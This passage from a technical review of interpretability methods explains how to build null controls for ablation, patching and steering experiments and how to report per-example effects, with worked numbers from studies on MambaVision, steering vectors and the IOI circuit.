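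For a patch, d is the donor's output minus the original output. In the invented example from the first section, the patch lowered the logit difference by 0.4 nats. Suppose ten scrambled versions of d lower it by 0.3 nats on average. The content effect is then 0.1 nats, and the other three quarters of the original effect does not depend on the content of d.

### Building the null

The simplest null is a random direction scaled to the length of d. This is usually a weak test because a random direction has little component along the directions that later layers use for the task. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, its typical cosine with any given direction is about 0.016 (1/√4096). A stricter test draws the direction from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, which favours directions along which activations ordinarily vary.

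Other nulls scramble the real perturbation. If d is (3, −1, 0, 2), shuffling its channels might give (0, 3, 2, −1), and flipping random signs might give (3, 1, 0, −2). All three vectors have the same length. The researcher uses the same shuffle or sign flips for every prompt, so the null varies across prompts as the real perturbation does. Flipping signs also keeps large values in their original channels.

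Steering experiments add a direction estimated from labelled examples. For the null comparison, the researcher can repeat the whole estimation with scrambled labels, or scale a random direction until it disrupts the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does.

| Null | What it shares with the real intervention | What a larger real effect rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Size and place | Size alone |
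| Shuffled channels | Also the set of values, and how they vary between prompts | A few large values, wherever they fall |
| Flipped signs | Also the size of the change in each channel | Channels that are sensitive to any large change |
| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | Examples, fitting procedure and length | An effect of the fitting procedure |
| Random direction matched on disruption | Disruption of unrelated prompts | General damage to the model's predictions |

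The nulls run roughly from the easiest to beat to the hardest, but the order can change from one model to another.

### Block ablation in MambaVision

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) applied shuffled and sign-flipped nulls to a family of image classifiers that cut an image into patches and treat the patches as tokens. Some blocks in these models move information between patches by attention, while others use Mamba, which reads the patches in sequence and carries a running summary. The researchers replaced each block's output with its average over 256 images, then tested ten shuffled versions of that perturbation. They ran every condition on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

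The smallest model, MambaVision-T, classifies 82.2% of these images correctly. Ablating any one of its 12 blocks lowered accuracy, by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points. The largest drop came from ablating the attention block L2B4, but shuffled perturbations at the same place lowered accuracy slightly more, by 1.29 points on average. The 1.13-point drop is therefore no evidence that the model's accuracy depends on what L2B4 computes, although by ordinary standards it would be very strong evidence. A paired test gives a p-value below 10⁻³⁸, and the drop is about twice as large as the next largest.

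Other blocks followed the same pattern. Damage from real and shuffled ablation had a rank correlation of 0.83 across the 12 blocks, and after correction for multiple tests, real ablation did clearly more damage only in L3B3 (C = 0.19 points). Most of the damage seems to depend on position. Among the attention blocks, null damage rose almost linearly with the size of the perturbation relative to the residual stream, and L2B4 received the largest perturbation. Some positions are also more fragile than others. With perturbations of about the same relative size, ablating an attention block did 0.58 points of damage and ablating a Mamba block did 0.08. Within each stage of MambaVision, all the Mamba blocks come before the attention blocks, so Kousar and Zia can't tell whether the fragility comes from the type of block or from its depth.

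These results are for clean photographs. When Kousar and Zia used 10,000 images with added noise, ablating the first Mamba block did 4.1 points more damage than its nulls did.

### Testing whether two effects are equal

Failing to find a difference between an ablation and its null doesn't show that they are equal, because the experiment may be too noisy to detect one. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any difference is negligible. The researcher chooses the largest difference that would be negligible, called the margin, and accepts equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin on either side of zero.

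Kousar and Zia set the margin for equality at 0.10 points after a pilot with one shuffle per block and before the main runs. The content effect averaged −0.016 points over the blocks of MambaVision-T, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The whole interval lies within the margin, so the test accepted equality.

They justify the margin on the grounds that it is 30% of the average damage from ablating one block (0.34 points) and that it falls within the null's spread, since the results of ten shuffles of a typical block covered a range of 0.17 points. The second argument is weaker than it looks. The standard deviation across shuffles was typically 0.05 points, so two random shuffles would usually differ by only about 0.06 points, and an average over 12 blocks would vary even less.

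A fixed margin is also easier to meet in a model where the damage is small. In the largest model, MambaVision-B, the average damage was only 0.11 points, so the content effect was almost bound to fall within a margin of 0.10. The average content effect was 0.037 points, which is within the margin even though it is a third of the damage and its interval excludes zero.

Averaging over blocks can also hide content effects, because positive and negative ones cancel. Kousar and Zia ran their method on two attention-only classifiers, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, to check that it could detect content at all. In one DeiT-Small layer, real ablation caused a drop of 9.7 points and the null a drop of 5.4, a content effect of 4.2 points. Yet the average effect over all its layers was −0.11, barely outside the margin.

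### Scaling the content effect by the damage

To compare models whose blocks do very different amounts of damage, Kousar and Zia define the content share:

R = √( Σ_b max(C_b² − v_b, 0) / Σ_b D_b² )

Here C_b is the content effect of block b, D_b is the damage from ablating it, and v_b is the sampling variance of C_b. The formula subtracts v_b because noise makes C_b² positive even when the true content effect is zero. A share of 0 means the nulls reproduce the damage of every block, and a share of 1 means the content effects are as large as the damage.

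Suppose a model has two blocks, with damage of 1.0 and 0.5 points, content effects of 0.6 and −0.3, and variances of 0.01 each. The average content effect is only 0.15 points, but R is √(0.43 / 1.25), or 0.59, because squaring the two effects keeps them from cancelling.

| Model | Average damage (points) | Blocks with a significant content effect | Content share, accuracy | Content share, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
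| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 2 of 12 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 1 of 15 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

MambaVision differs considerably from the other two models in its number of significant blocks, but its content share for accuracy is similar to Swin-T's. Kousar and Zia conclude that MambaVision is unusual mainly in how little damage losing one block does. The estimate for MambaVision-B is too noisy to distinguish from zero.

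DeiT-Small's share of 0.91 needs careful interpretation, because squaring also counts cases where the null did more damage than the real ablation. In the model's first layer, the real ablation lowered performance by 1.4 points and the null lowered it by 10.1. This layer contributes about three quarters of the sum in the numerator. Without it, the share falls to about 0.46, close to that of MambaVision-S.

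### Accuracy, confidence and the number of shuffles

Whether ablating a block does more damage than its null, an equally large perturbation at the same place, can depend on the output measure. Ablating L3B3 in MambaVision-T reduced accuracy more than its null did, but the null reduced the log-probability of the right class more. Almost every block's effect on log-probability differed clearly from its null's, though by no more than about 0.1 nats.

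Kousar and Zia trace the disagreement to confidence. MambaVision-T is underconfident: it gives its chosen class an average probability of 61% but is right 82% of the time. An ablation that makes its predictions sharper can therefore raise the right class's probability on average while causing more errors. The rank of the right class doesn't change when all the logits grow or shrink by the same factor, so it separates changes in the ordering of the classes from this kind of change in confidence. For L2B4, the average of log(1 + rank) rose by 0.0238 under real ablation, 0.0235 under shuffling and 0.0229 under sign flips. The blocks thus differed from their nulls mainly in how they changed the model's confidence, not its ordering of the classes.

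The number of null draws matters too. Three blocks of MambaVision-B seemed to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points with a single shuffle, but the effects shrank to between 0.00 and 0.09 with ten, and none remained significant. The effect for the first block of Swin-T fell from 1.65 points to 0.32. Even the smaller figure is doubtful, because that block's null damage had a standard deviation of 1.32 points across shuffles. The average of ten shuffles therefore has a standard error of about 0.42, which is larger than the effect. Kousar and Zia still count the block as significant because their confidence intervals reflect the choice of images but not the choice of shuffles.

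### Nulls for several blocks at once

A block may carry useful content even if an equally large perturbation at the same place has the same effect as removing it. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the six separate drops. If blocks are redundant, a test that removes one at a time can miss useful content in them.

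The group needs its own null, and shuffling each block independently makes that null too weak. If two blocks push the residual stream in the same direction, two perturbations of length 1 add up to one of length 2. Independent shuffles make them nearly perpendicular, so the total length falls to about 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore also applied the same shuffle to all blocks in a stage, which preserves the angles between the blocks' perturbations.

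| Blocks removed together | Real ablation (points) | Independent shuffles | Shared shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba blocks | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Six attention blocks | 20.6 | 4.2 | 7.8 |

Against the stricter null, the attention blocks have a content effect of 12.8 points, more than half of the damage. So what these blocks compute matters, although testing L2B4 alone did not show this. For pairs of blocks, the choice of null changed the conclusion. Kousar and Zia examined the four pairs that interacted most strongly. With independent shuffles, ablating each pair seemed to do extra damage because of the pair's content, but with shared shuffles this held only for the neighbouring blocks L2B4 and L2B5.

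### Nulls for steering directions

Steering vectors are perturbations by design, so the same doubt applies to them. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared steering vectors with three kinds of null in four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj built the vector for each behaviour, such as flattery or refusal, by averaging the difference in activations between paired answers, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, steering raised the probability of the intended answer on new examples by an average of 12.4 percentage points.

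For every combination, Raj drew 20 null directions of each of three kinds. The first kind was random and had the same length as the real vector. The second came from the same pairs as the real vector, but with the two answers in each pair swapped at random. The third was random, with its strength adjusted so that its effect on next-token predictions, measured on 48 prompts about other behaviours, was within 10% of the real vector's. All three kinds had average effects within half a percentage point of zero.

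Raj also counted how often the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its 20 nulls, and these counts show a difference between the nulls that is not visible in the averages. Of the 109 combinations, the real vector did so in 105 against random directions, 92 against directions matched on disruption, and 79 against scrambled labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, it did so against scrambled labels in only 17 of 32 combinations.

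A likely reason is that scrambling doesn't remove the content. Write each pair's difference as v + e_i, where v is the real direction and e_i is whatever is particular to that pair. Swapping answers at random gives each difference a sign s_i of +1 or −1, and the average over n pairs becomes

(Σ s_i / n) v + Σ s_i e_i / n

The first term still points along v, or directly against it. It is small before rescaling, but so is the second term. If v makes up a quarter of the squared length of a typical difference, the scrambled direction will usually have a cosine with v of around 0.5 in absolute value. These nulls push the behaviour up about as often as down, so their average effect is near zero even when individual nulls have large effects. As with random heads, the spread of the nulls matters as well as their mean.

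Random directions can also have a consistent effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo 3.1 32B while it wrote stories, using a direction that predicts whether the next event will change a relationship between characters. Without steering, about 40% of events changed a relationship. For comparison, they added one random direction of equal size, at right angles to the real one.

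| Strength | Real direction added | Real direction subtracted | Random direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 points | −24.4 points | −6.6 points |
| 32 | +26.1 points | −32.7 points | −7.8 points |

If any disturbance of this size would have the same effect as the random direction, then part of the fall from subtracting the real direction is not specific to that direction, and the rise from adding it is larger than it first appears. At strength 16, adding the real direction gives a result 23.7 points higher than the random direction does, and subtracting it gives one 17.8 points lower, so steering still works both ways. But Jung and colleagues point out that one random direction is a limited control.

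### A direction that beats one null and fails another

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether a model explaining its answer uses the information that led to it. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards to explain their choice, two of the models mentioned the cue in fewer than 2% of cases and the third in 6.4%. The explanation might still have depended on the cue without mentioning it.

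To find out, Eftekharizadeh changed which wrong option the cue named and recorded how the model's internal state changed. From these changes he estimated a direction for each pair of options. In Llama 3.2 3B, the estimates explained 95% of the variation on held-out questions (R² = 0.95). He then erased the relevant direction v from the state h at the end of the original question,

h ← h − (h · v) v

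and measured how far the model's prediction for the first token of its explanation moved. The scale runs from 0, for no movement, to 1, for the movement caused by actually changing the cue.

Erasing the direction moved the prediction by 0.0028, or 0.28% of the natural change. This was the largest such effect in the study, and in all three runs it was larger than the effect of erasing a random direction with the activations' covariance. A researcher using only that control could have reported that the explanation depends on the cue. But directions fitted to scrambled option labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand to accept a result only if the upper confidence bound on this share was below 50%, so the result failed.

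The scrambled directions had the same weakness as Raj's. They are combinations of state changes that the cue caused, and the identity of the named option explains nearly all the variation in those changes, so the directions probably still encode something about the cue. Eftekharizadeh describes the null as a stress test that doesn't isolate the cue's identity. On this reading, the failure shows that the chosen direction did little more than other cue-related directions, not that the cue was irrelevant. Either way, the effect left after subtracting the null was tiny, about 0.1% of the change that a different cue would have produced.

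In another test, Eftekharizadeh copied the states of whole components from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it. This moved the output measure by 0.194 when the source run had the same cue and by 0.189 when it had the other cue. Apparently almost any source would have moved it, so the movement isn't evidence that the cue's content was transferred.

### The result that passed

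One result did meet the standard. In Llama 3.2 1B, Eftekharizadeh replaced the state's component along the direction with the value it takes under the other cue, instead of erasing it. This moved the prediction by 0.00047 on the same scale, with a 95% interval from 0.00020 to 0.00075. The effect exceeded both nulls in all three runs.

Eftekharizadeh hedges for two reasons. The first is that the edits differed in size. Giving two directions the same length doesn't make their edits equally large, because the size of an edit depends on the state. If the state is (10, 1), erasing the first coordinate changes it by 10, while erasing the second changes it by 1. In this experiment, the real edit was almost three times as large as the scrambled-label edit and about twelve times as large as the covariance-matched one. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, a scrambled-label direction with the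 same effect per unit of edit size would have reproduced only about 37% of the real effect. That is below the 50% limit, so the result could have passed just because the real edit was larger.

His second reason is that the model was always explaining the same answer, so a cue naming a different option also contradicted that answer. The effect might come from that contradiction rather than from which option the cue named.

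Size may still explain an ablation's effect even when the control ablation is matched for size. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ablated sparse-autoencoder features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned step by step first. Removing these shared features lowered the probability of the answer, while removing unshared features with matched total size had almost no effect. But removing the same number of the most strongly active features, whether shared or not, lowered the probability slightly more. The shared features may therefore matter because they are among the strongest, rather than because the reasoning also uses them.

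### Networks with randomised weights

These nulls all change the intervention, but one can instead apply the whole method unchanged to a different network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The researchers deliberately ran thousands of tests without correcting for how many they ran, so a standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures.

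The equivalent test in interpretability is to run the full analysis on a network with random weights, which has the same architecture as the trained network but none of its learned computation. Repeating this with new random weights gives a distribution to compare with the trained network's result. The position paper collects cases in which saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches produced plausible explanations of random networks. In its own test of classifiers that read information from activations, the comparison removed some false discoveries and greatly reduced the apparent size of others.

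A result that beats the random-network null can't be due only to the architecture, the inputs or the flexibility of the method. But an ablation can pass this test almost automatically. In the indirect object task, a random network has no preference for the right name, so removing a head can't take that preference away. The test is more useful for the circuit search that precedes the ablation. If an automatic method also finds small circuits that reproduce a random network's outputs, high faithfulness alone is weak evidence that the method has found a learned mechanism.

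Less drastic versions change only part of the network and don't require training a new model. A researcher can reset the weights of one block to test whether the result depends on what that block learned, or use a checkpoint from partway through training to test whether the result appeared before the ability it is supposed to explain. Randomly rotating one layer's activations preserves their lengths and the angles between them, but they no longer match the weights in later layers.

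The position paper calls passing such tests "a low bar". A trained network can have redundant routes, so incompatible explanations may all do better than the random network. To choose between them, the researcher needs interventions for which the explanations predict different results.

### When the null itself does too much damage

Scrambled perturbations can do the kind of damage described earlier because they can produce activations that never occur in training. The clearest case is DeiT-Small's first layer, where the null did seven times as much damage as the real ablation. Shuffling moves large values into channels where values are normally small. If the same thing happened in MambaVision, the extra damage from the null could have hidden a real content effect.

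Kousar and Zia checked this with sign flips, which preserve the size of the change in each channel. The average content effect in MambaVision-T was −0.005 points with sign flips and −0.016 with shuffling. They conclude that this rules out the problem. That is slightly too strong, because a vector with the right sizes and wrong signs can still be a combination that never occurs.

They also tried resample ablation, which replaces a block's output with its output on another image. The ranking of the blocks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.96 with mean ablation), and ablating L2B4 again did the most damage. However, this test can't confirm that the damage is equal, because its perturbations are larger. The other image's output varies around the average as much as the original does, so resampling moves the output about √2 times as far as mean ablation does.

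Researchers can quickly check how concentrated a perturbation is before shuffling it. In five of MambaVision-T's blocks, the largest channel's typical change was 7 to 13 times that of the median channel. Shuffling did more damage than flipping signs in four of those five, so sign flips are the safer choice for perturbations this concentrated.

A poorly chosen average can also hide a content effect. When Kousar and Zia tested MambaVision-T on larger images, the average content effect was 0.23 points if they recalculated each block's mean output at the new size, but −0.005 if they reused the means from smaller images. The mismatched means added the same kind of unusual disturbance to both the real ablation and the null, which hid the difference between them.

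A null that is too harsh can only make the content effect look smaller. An effect that clearly exceeds it is therefore still good evidence, but an effect that doesn't exceed it shows little until a gentler null gives the same result. If the null is too mild, for example because it makes smaller edits than the real intervention, an effect that fails to exceed it is informative, but one that exceeds it isn't.

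## Moving from the average effect to the effect on each example

An ablation can beat every random and matched control on average and still do nothing on most prompts, or do the opposite of what the researcher predicted on many of them. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the logit difference by an average of 0.4 nats over 100 prompts. Here are three sets of results with that average, counting a fall as positive and a rise as negative:

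| Effect on the 100 prompts (nats) | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Sign consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 on all of them | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| +2.0 on 20, 0 on 80 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.80 | 20% |
| +1.0 on 70, −1.0 on 30 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 70% |

Sign consistency is the share of prompts on which the effect goes in the predicted direction, here a fall.

If the fall is 0.4 nats on every prompt, the results support the claim that the head contributes to the answer on all the prompts tested. If 20 prompts account for the whole effect, ablating the head cuts the odds of the right name by a factor of about 7 on those prompts and has no effect on the others. That supports a claim about one kind of prompt, provided the researcher can say what kind it is.

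If ablating the head helps the model on 30 prompts, the results are evidence against the claim that the head favours the right name. The head might instead add one nat to whichever name comes first in the sentence. Ablating it would then lower the logit difference by one nat when the right name comes first and raise it by one nat when the right name comes second. The average drop would be 0.4 nats only because the right name came first in 70 of the 100 prompts. With 50 prompts of each kind, the average would be zero.

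A significance test wouldn't reveal any of this, because the mean is more than four standard errors above zero in both of the uneven cases. Sign consistency can't replace the mean, since it ignores the size of each effect. Ninety-nine falls of 0.01 nats and one rise of 5 nats give a sign consistency of 99% but an average rise of 0.04 nats.

### Measuring the effect on a single prompt

Statisticians distinguish the average treatment effect from the individual treatment effect. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) traces both to work by Donald Rubin in 1974. The conditional average treatment effect, the average within a subgroup, dates from 1983.

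A drug trial can estimate the average effect but not the effect on each patient, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Suppose that 70% of patients recover with the drug and 30% without it. The trial would produce these results whether the drug cured 40% of patients and harmed nobody, or cured 70% and harmed the 30% who would have recovered without it.

Researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, but they can run a deterministic network on the same prompt with and without an ablation. Mechanistic Validity's *Rubin Potential Outcomes / CATE*, an online guide that applies Rubin's framework to ablation, still applies the limit for patients to networks. Anyone who has computed an average ablation effect from paired runs already has the individual effects and can report them.

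Some experiments have a random element. If the replacement activation comes from a donor prompt, the measured effect depends on both the donor and the original prompt, so the researcher should average over several donors for each original prompt before comparing prompts. If the model samples its answers at random, comparing logits instead avoids the randomness from sampling.

### Steering vectors that push inputs the wrong way

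The best evidence that individual effects vary comes from activation steering. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of which cover a single trait or opinion. For each dataset, they built a steering vector from paired answers, as in Raj's experiments, and added it to the activations of two chat models at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. For each input, they fitted a straight line to the logit difference between the two answers as the strength changed. A positive slope means steering works as intended, and they call an input with a negative slope anti-steerable.

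Every dataset had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the trait.

Part of the cause was the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether A or B stood for the trait, but the vectors still worked better when it was one particular letter, which differed between datasets. This preference can produce anti-steerable inputs. Suppose a vector adds 0.4 nats to the intended answer and 1 nat to the letter A. The total effect is +1.4 nats when A is the intended answer and −0.6 nats when B is, so the average is 0.4 nats but half the inputs move the wrong way. The letter, and sometimes the choice between "Yes" and "No", explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others.

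In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B, running each test prompt with and without steering. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that they moved the wrong way under steering, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. They also built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, all of which had a positive average effect, but none clearly reduced the share of anti-steerable inputs.

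Their explanation is that a steering vector is an average of many differences between activations, so it describes each difference fairly well if they point in similar directions but may describe almost none of them if they point in many. Datasets whose differences pointed in more similar directions did have larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. So did datasets in which the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the vector.

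Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. They computed a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance among activations for intended answers + total variance among activations for the opposite answers)

Here μ is the steering vector. The ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well steering worked, and controlling for the dataset or the layer barely reduced the correlation. In simulated activations with a known true direction, the ratio closely tracked how well the fitted vector matched that direction. This suggests that steering often fails because the researcher found the wrong direction, though Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that their evidence is correlational.

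Braun's longer thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), goes further and attributes the failures to using a single straight direction for behaviours that the model often represents non-linearly. The correlations fit this account, but they also fit other explanations that Tan and colleagues raise, such as poor training data or a behaviour that the model treats as several separate ones. Bhattarai and Alhanai measure the slope of each dataset's average, so their ratio predicts which datasets will steer well but not which inputs will go wrong.

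Two other studies look at individual prompts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts the prompts on which steering failed to make the target the model's top prediction. In 30 to 90% of these failures, depending on the group of tests, the prompt's activation already pointed away from the steering direction. In another 10 to 27%, the model was unusually sensitive to perturbations of any kind. The categories come from automatic clustering and overlap considerably, so they are a rough guide. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. Much stronger steering almost always moved the logit difference but often made the model's text incoherent or off-topic.

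### Effects that are reliably backwards

A low sign consistency can mean that the effect's sign varies across examples, or that it is consistently the opposite of the one predicted. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in attention head outputs that are strongly active when a concept is present, yet reliably suppress the concept when a researcher adds them. For such a direction, a sign consistency near 0% is good evidence of a causal role, and refutes only the assumption that a direction which detects a concept also promotes it.

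*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports a similar result for one head whose output represents demographic identity. Patching this head between prompts about different groups was expected to move the predictions towards the donor's group. For one type of identity, the predictions moved away from that group instead, and the result was worse than with random heads in all 12 pairs of groups. Twelve coin flips have a 1 in 4,096 chance of all landing on one chosen side. This was the most consistent effect in the comparison, and reporting only its p-value would have made it look like support for the hypothesis.

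### The illusion from population statistics

Averages can also hide the fact that an explanation covers only part of a dataset. The forum note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* gives the simplest version of the argument. If a dataset combines prompts on which an intervention has the predicted effect with prompts on which it has none, the average still moves in the predicted direction. A researcher who looks only at the average will therefore conclude that the hypothesis holds for the whole dataset.

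The note's author had encountered this twice. In one case, a sparse-autoencoder feature seemed important for the IOI task when the author measured its effect over all the prompts. But the feature was involved only in BABA prompts, where the repeated name comes first, as in the milk prompt about John and Mary, and not in ABBA prompts, which would begin with "Mary and John". The other case was a steering vector for belief in gun rights. The average rose smoothly with steering strength, but a significant fraction of individual examples moved the other way.

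In the comments, a reader pointed out that the weakness affects any method that summarises a model's behaviour over a selected dataset, not just sparse autoencoders. Shapley values and integrated gradients share it, and researchers in explainable machine learning have written about it for years. Readers also asked whether the circuit's causal role was therefore spurious, and whether a good measure should require an effect on individual samples as well as on average.

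The author had no complete solution, but recommended reporting the variance alongside the mean. A researcher who suspects a cause in advance can also measure how much of the variance it explains, as Tan and colleagues did with answer letters. Testing many possible causes until one seems to explain the variance would be p-hacking. The author guessed that the IOI circuit would pass such a check, but hadn't tested this rigorously.

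Removing examples until the variance falls would also be p-hacking. In the invented set with 70 falls and 30 rises, deleting the 30 rises leaves an average fall of 1 nat, a standard deviation of zero and a sign consistency of 100%. But about 30% of new prompts from the same source would still show a rise. A researcher can legitimately restrict the claim to prompts where the right name comes first, because anyone can check that property before running the ablation. The researcher can then test the restricted claim on new prompts.

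Researchers can make a similar mistake with sign consistency. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) first tested for an average effect and did not find it. The researchers then tested whether they could predict the sign of each effect. They acknowledge that they changed the target after seeing the result, and that the new test needs independent replication. Because 55 of the effects were negative and 27 were positive, always guessing "negative" would have been right 67% of the time, so they also report a measure that gives the two signs equal weight.

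### Mechanisms that act on only some inputs

A feature that is active only on BABA prompts can still be part of a correct explanation. The model may process the two name orders differently, and a correct explanation would then include parts that do nothing on half of the prompts.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of this in GPT-2 small. Its method uses a single run of the model on one prompt to trace which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did. The resulting IOI circuits formed distinct clusters that depended heavily on the order of the names, and the heads in different clusters received different signals. In Pythia 160M, the clusters depended more on small changes in wording. Miller and colleagues found that the original IOI circuit's performance also depends on name order, with the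 circuit consistently recovering more of the model's logit difference on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts.

A single circuit can combine several mechanisms and still score well. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two tasks, addition and recalling which object a text had placed in which box. They searched for a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using only addition prompts, only box prompts, or an equal mixture, and kept 5% of the model's connections each time.

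| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit failed on the other task, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet the mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, and 98% of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of the single-task circuits. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could have concluded that the model handles both tasks the same way.

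Rai and colleagues then compared variants of a single task, such as active and passive sentences. In 43 of 136 pairs of circuits, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. One of the largest differences was in Qwen 2.5 7B, where a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

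However, finding different circuits in different subgroups isn't enough to show that the mechanisms differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found only with words of one frequency also helped the models copy words of other frequencies. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with words of the same frequency also produced different circuits.

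To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules and confirmed by ablation that the models used separate components for each rule. In these models, the tests found differences in both structure and function. So the relevant evidence is whether a circuit found on one subgroup works on another, as in Rai and colleagues' comparison, not how many connections the two circuits share.

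### Circuits on their worst inputs

Researchers can also search for the inputs on which an explanation does worst. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* for the IOI circuit, the documentation circuit and the later-year circuit. For each circuit, they paired 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts, took the replacement activations from the corrupted prompt, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's.

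| Circuit | Mean (nats) | 99th percentile | Worst of a million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst inputs themselves were more informative than the numbers. For IOI, they often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may be inactive on most prompts but active on these. For the documentation circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter named "file". On those pairs, the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it.

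The later-year circuit's failures were milder and easier to explain. They occurred when the clean prompt contained a late year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, and the corrupted prompt contained an early year, which leaves many. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit and the model gave the same top answer.

The circuit's average divergence of 5.15 nats is already large, so these results don't show a circuit that fails only on rare prompts. In geometric average, the circuit gives the tokens the model predicts about 170 times less probability than the model does. One likely reason for the large divergence is that the corrupted prompts could differ from the clean ones in object and place as well as names. The worst IOI pair was 5.6 standard deviations above the mean, but the largest of a million independent draws from a normal distribution would typically be almost 5 above it.

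Anyone who sees a pattern among the worst cases should also compare its frequency there with its frequency in the whole dataset. The IOI dataset has only eight objects, so about a quarter of its prompts involve a kiss or a necklace. A few such prompts among the worst ten would be unsurprising, though Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give further evidence for the romantic pattern.

### Whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes

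A circuit that explains how a model chooses its answers should choose the same wrong answers as the model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured agreement separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. With mean ablation, the original circuit and three found automatically agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

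The original circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and reproduced 15.2% of the model's errors. Across all prompts, it agreed with the model about 98.8% of the time. A rule that always chose the right name would agree 99.1% of the time and reproduce none of the errors. Any circuit that solves the task is therefore almost guaranteed to have high overall agreement with the model, even if it solves the task differently.

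Errors might be harder to reproduce because the model's top answers were nearly tied on those prompts, so any small disturbance changes the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers on which the model was equally close to a tie. The gap remained for every circuit on IOI, but it shrank or reversed for some circuits on multiple-choice science questions. Results were more mixed on the documentation task, where one automatically discovered circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers (69.4% against 65.6%).

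For IOI, they also found much of what was missing. They added 63 outputs of particular heads at particular positions to the original circuit and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors.

| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Correct answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| With the 63 selected outputs | 75.1% | 98.9% |
| With a constant push towards the wrong name | 20.4% | 98.9% |

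Random extensions with matched structure reproduced 17.3% to 41.3% of the errors, so neither the new circuit's larger size nor a general tendency to make mistakes can explain most of the improvement.

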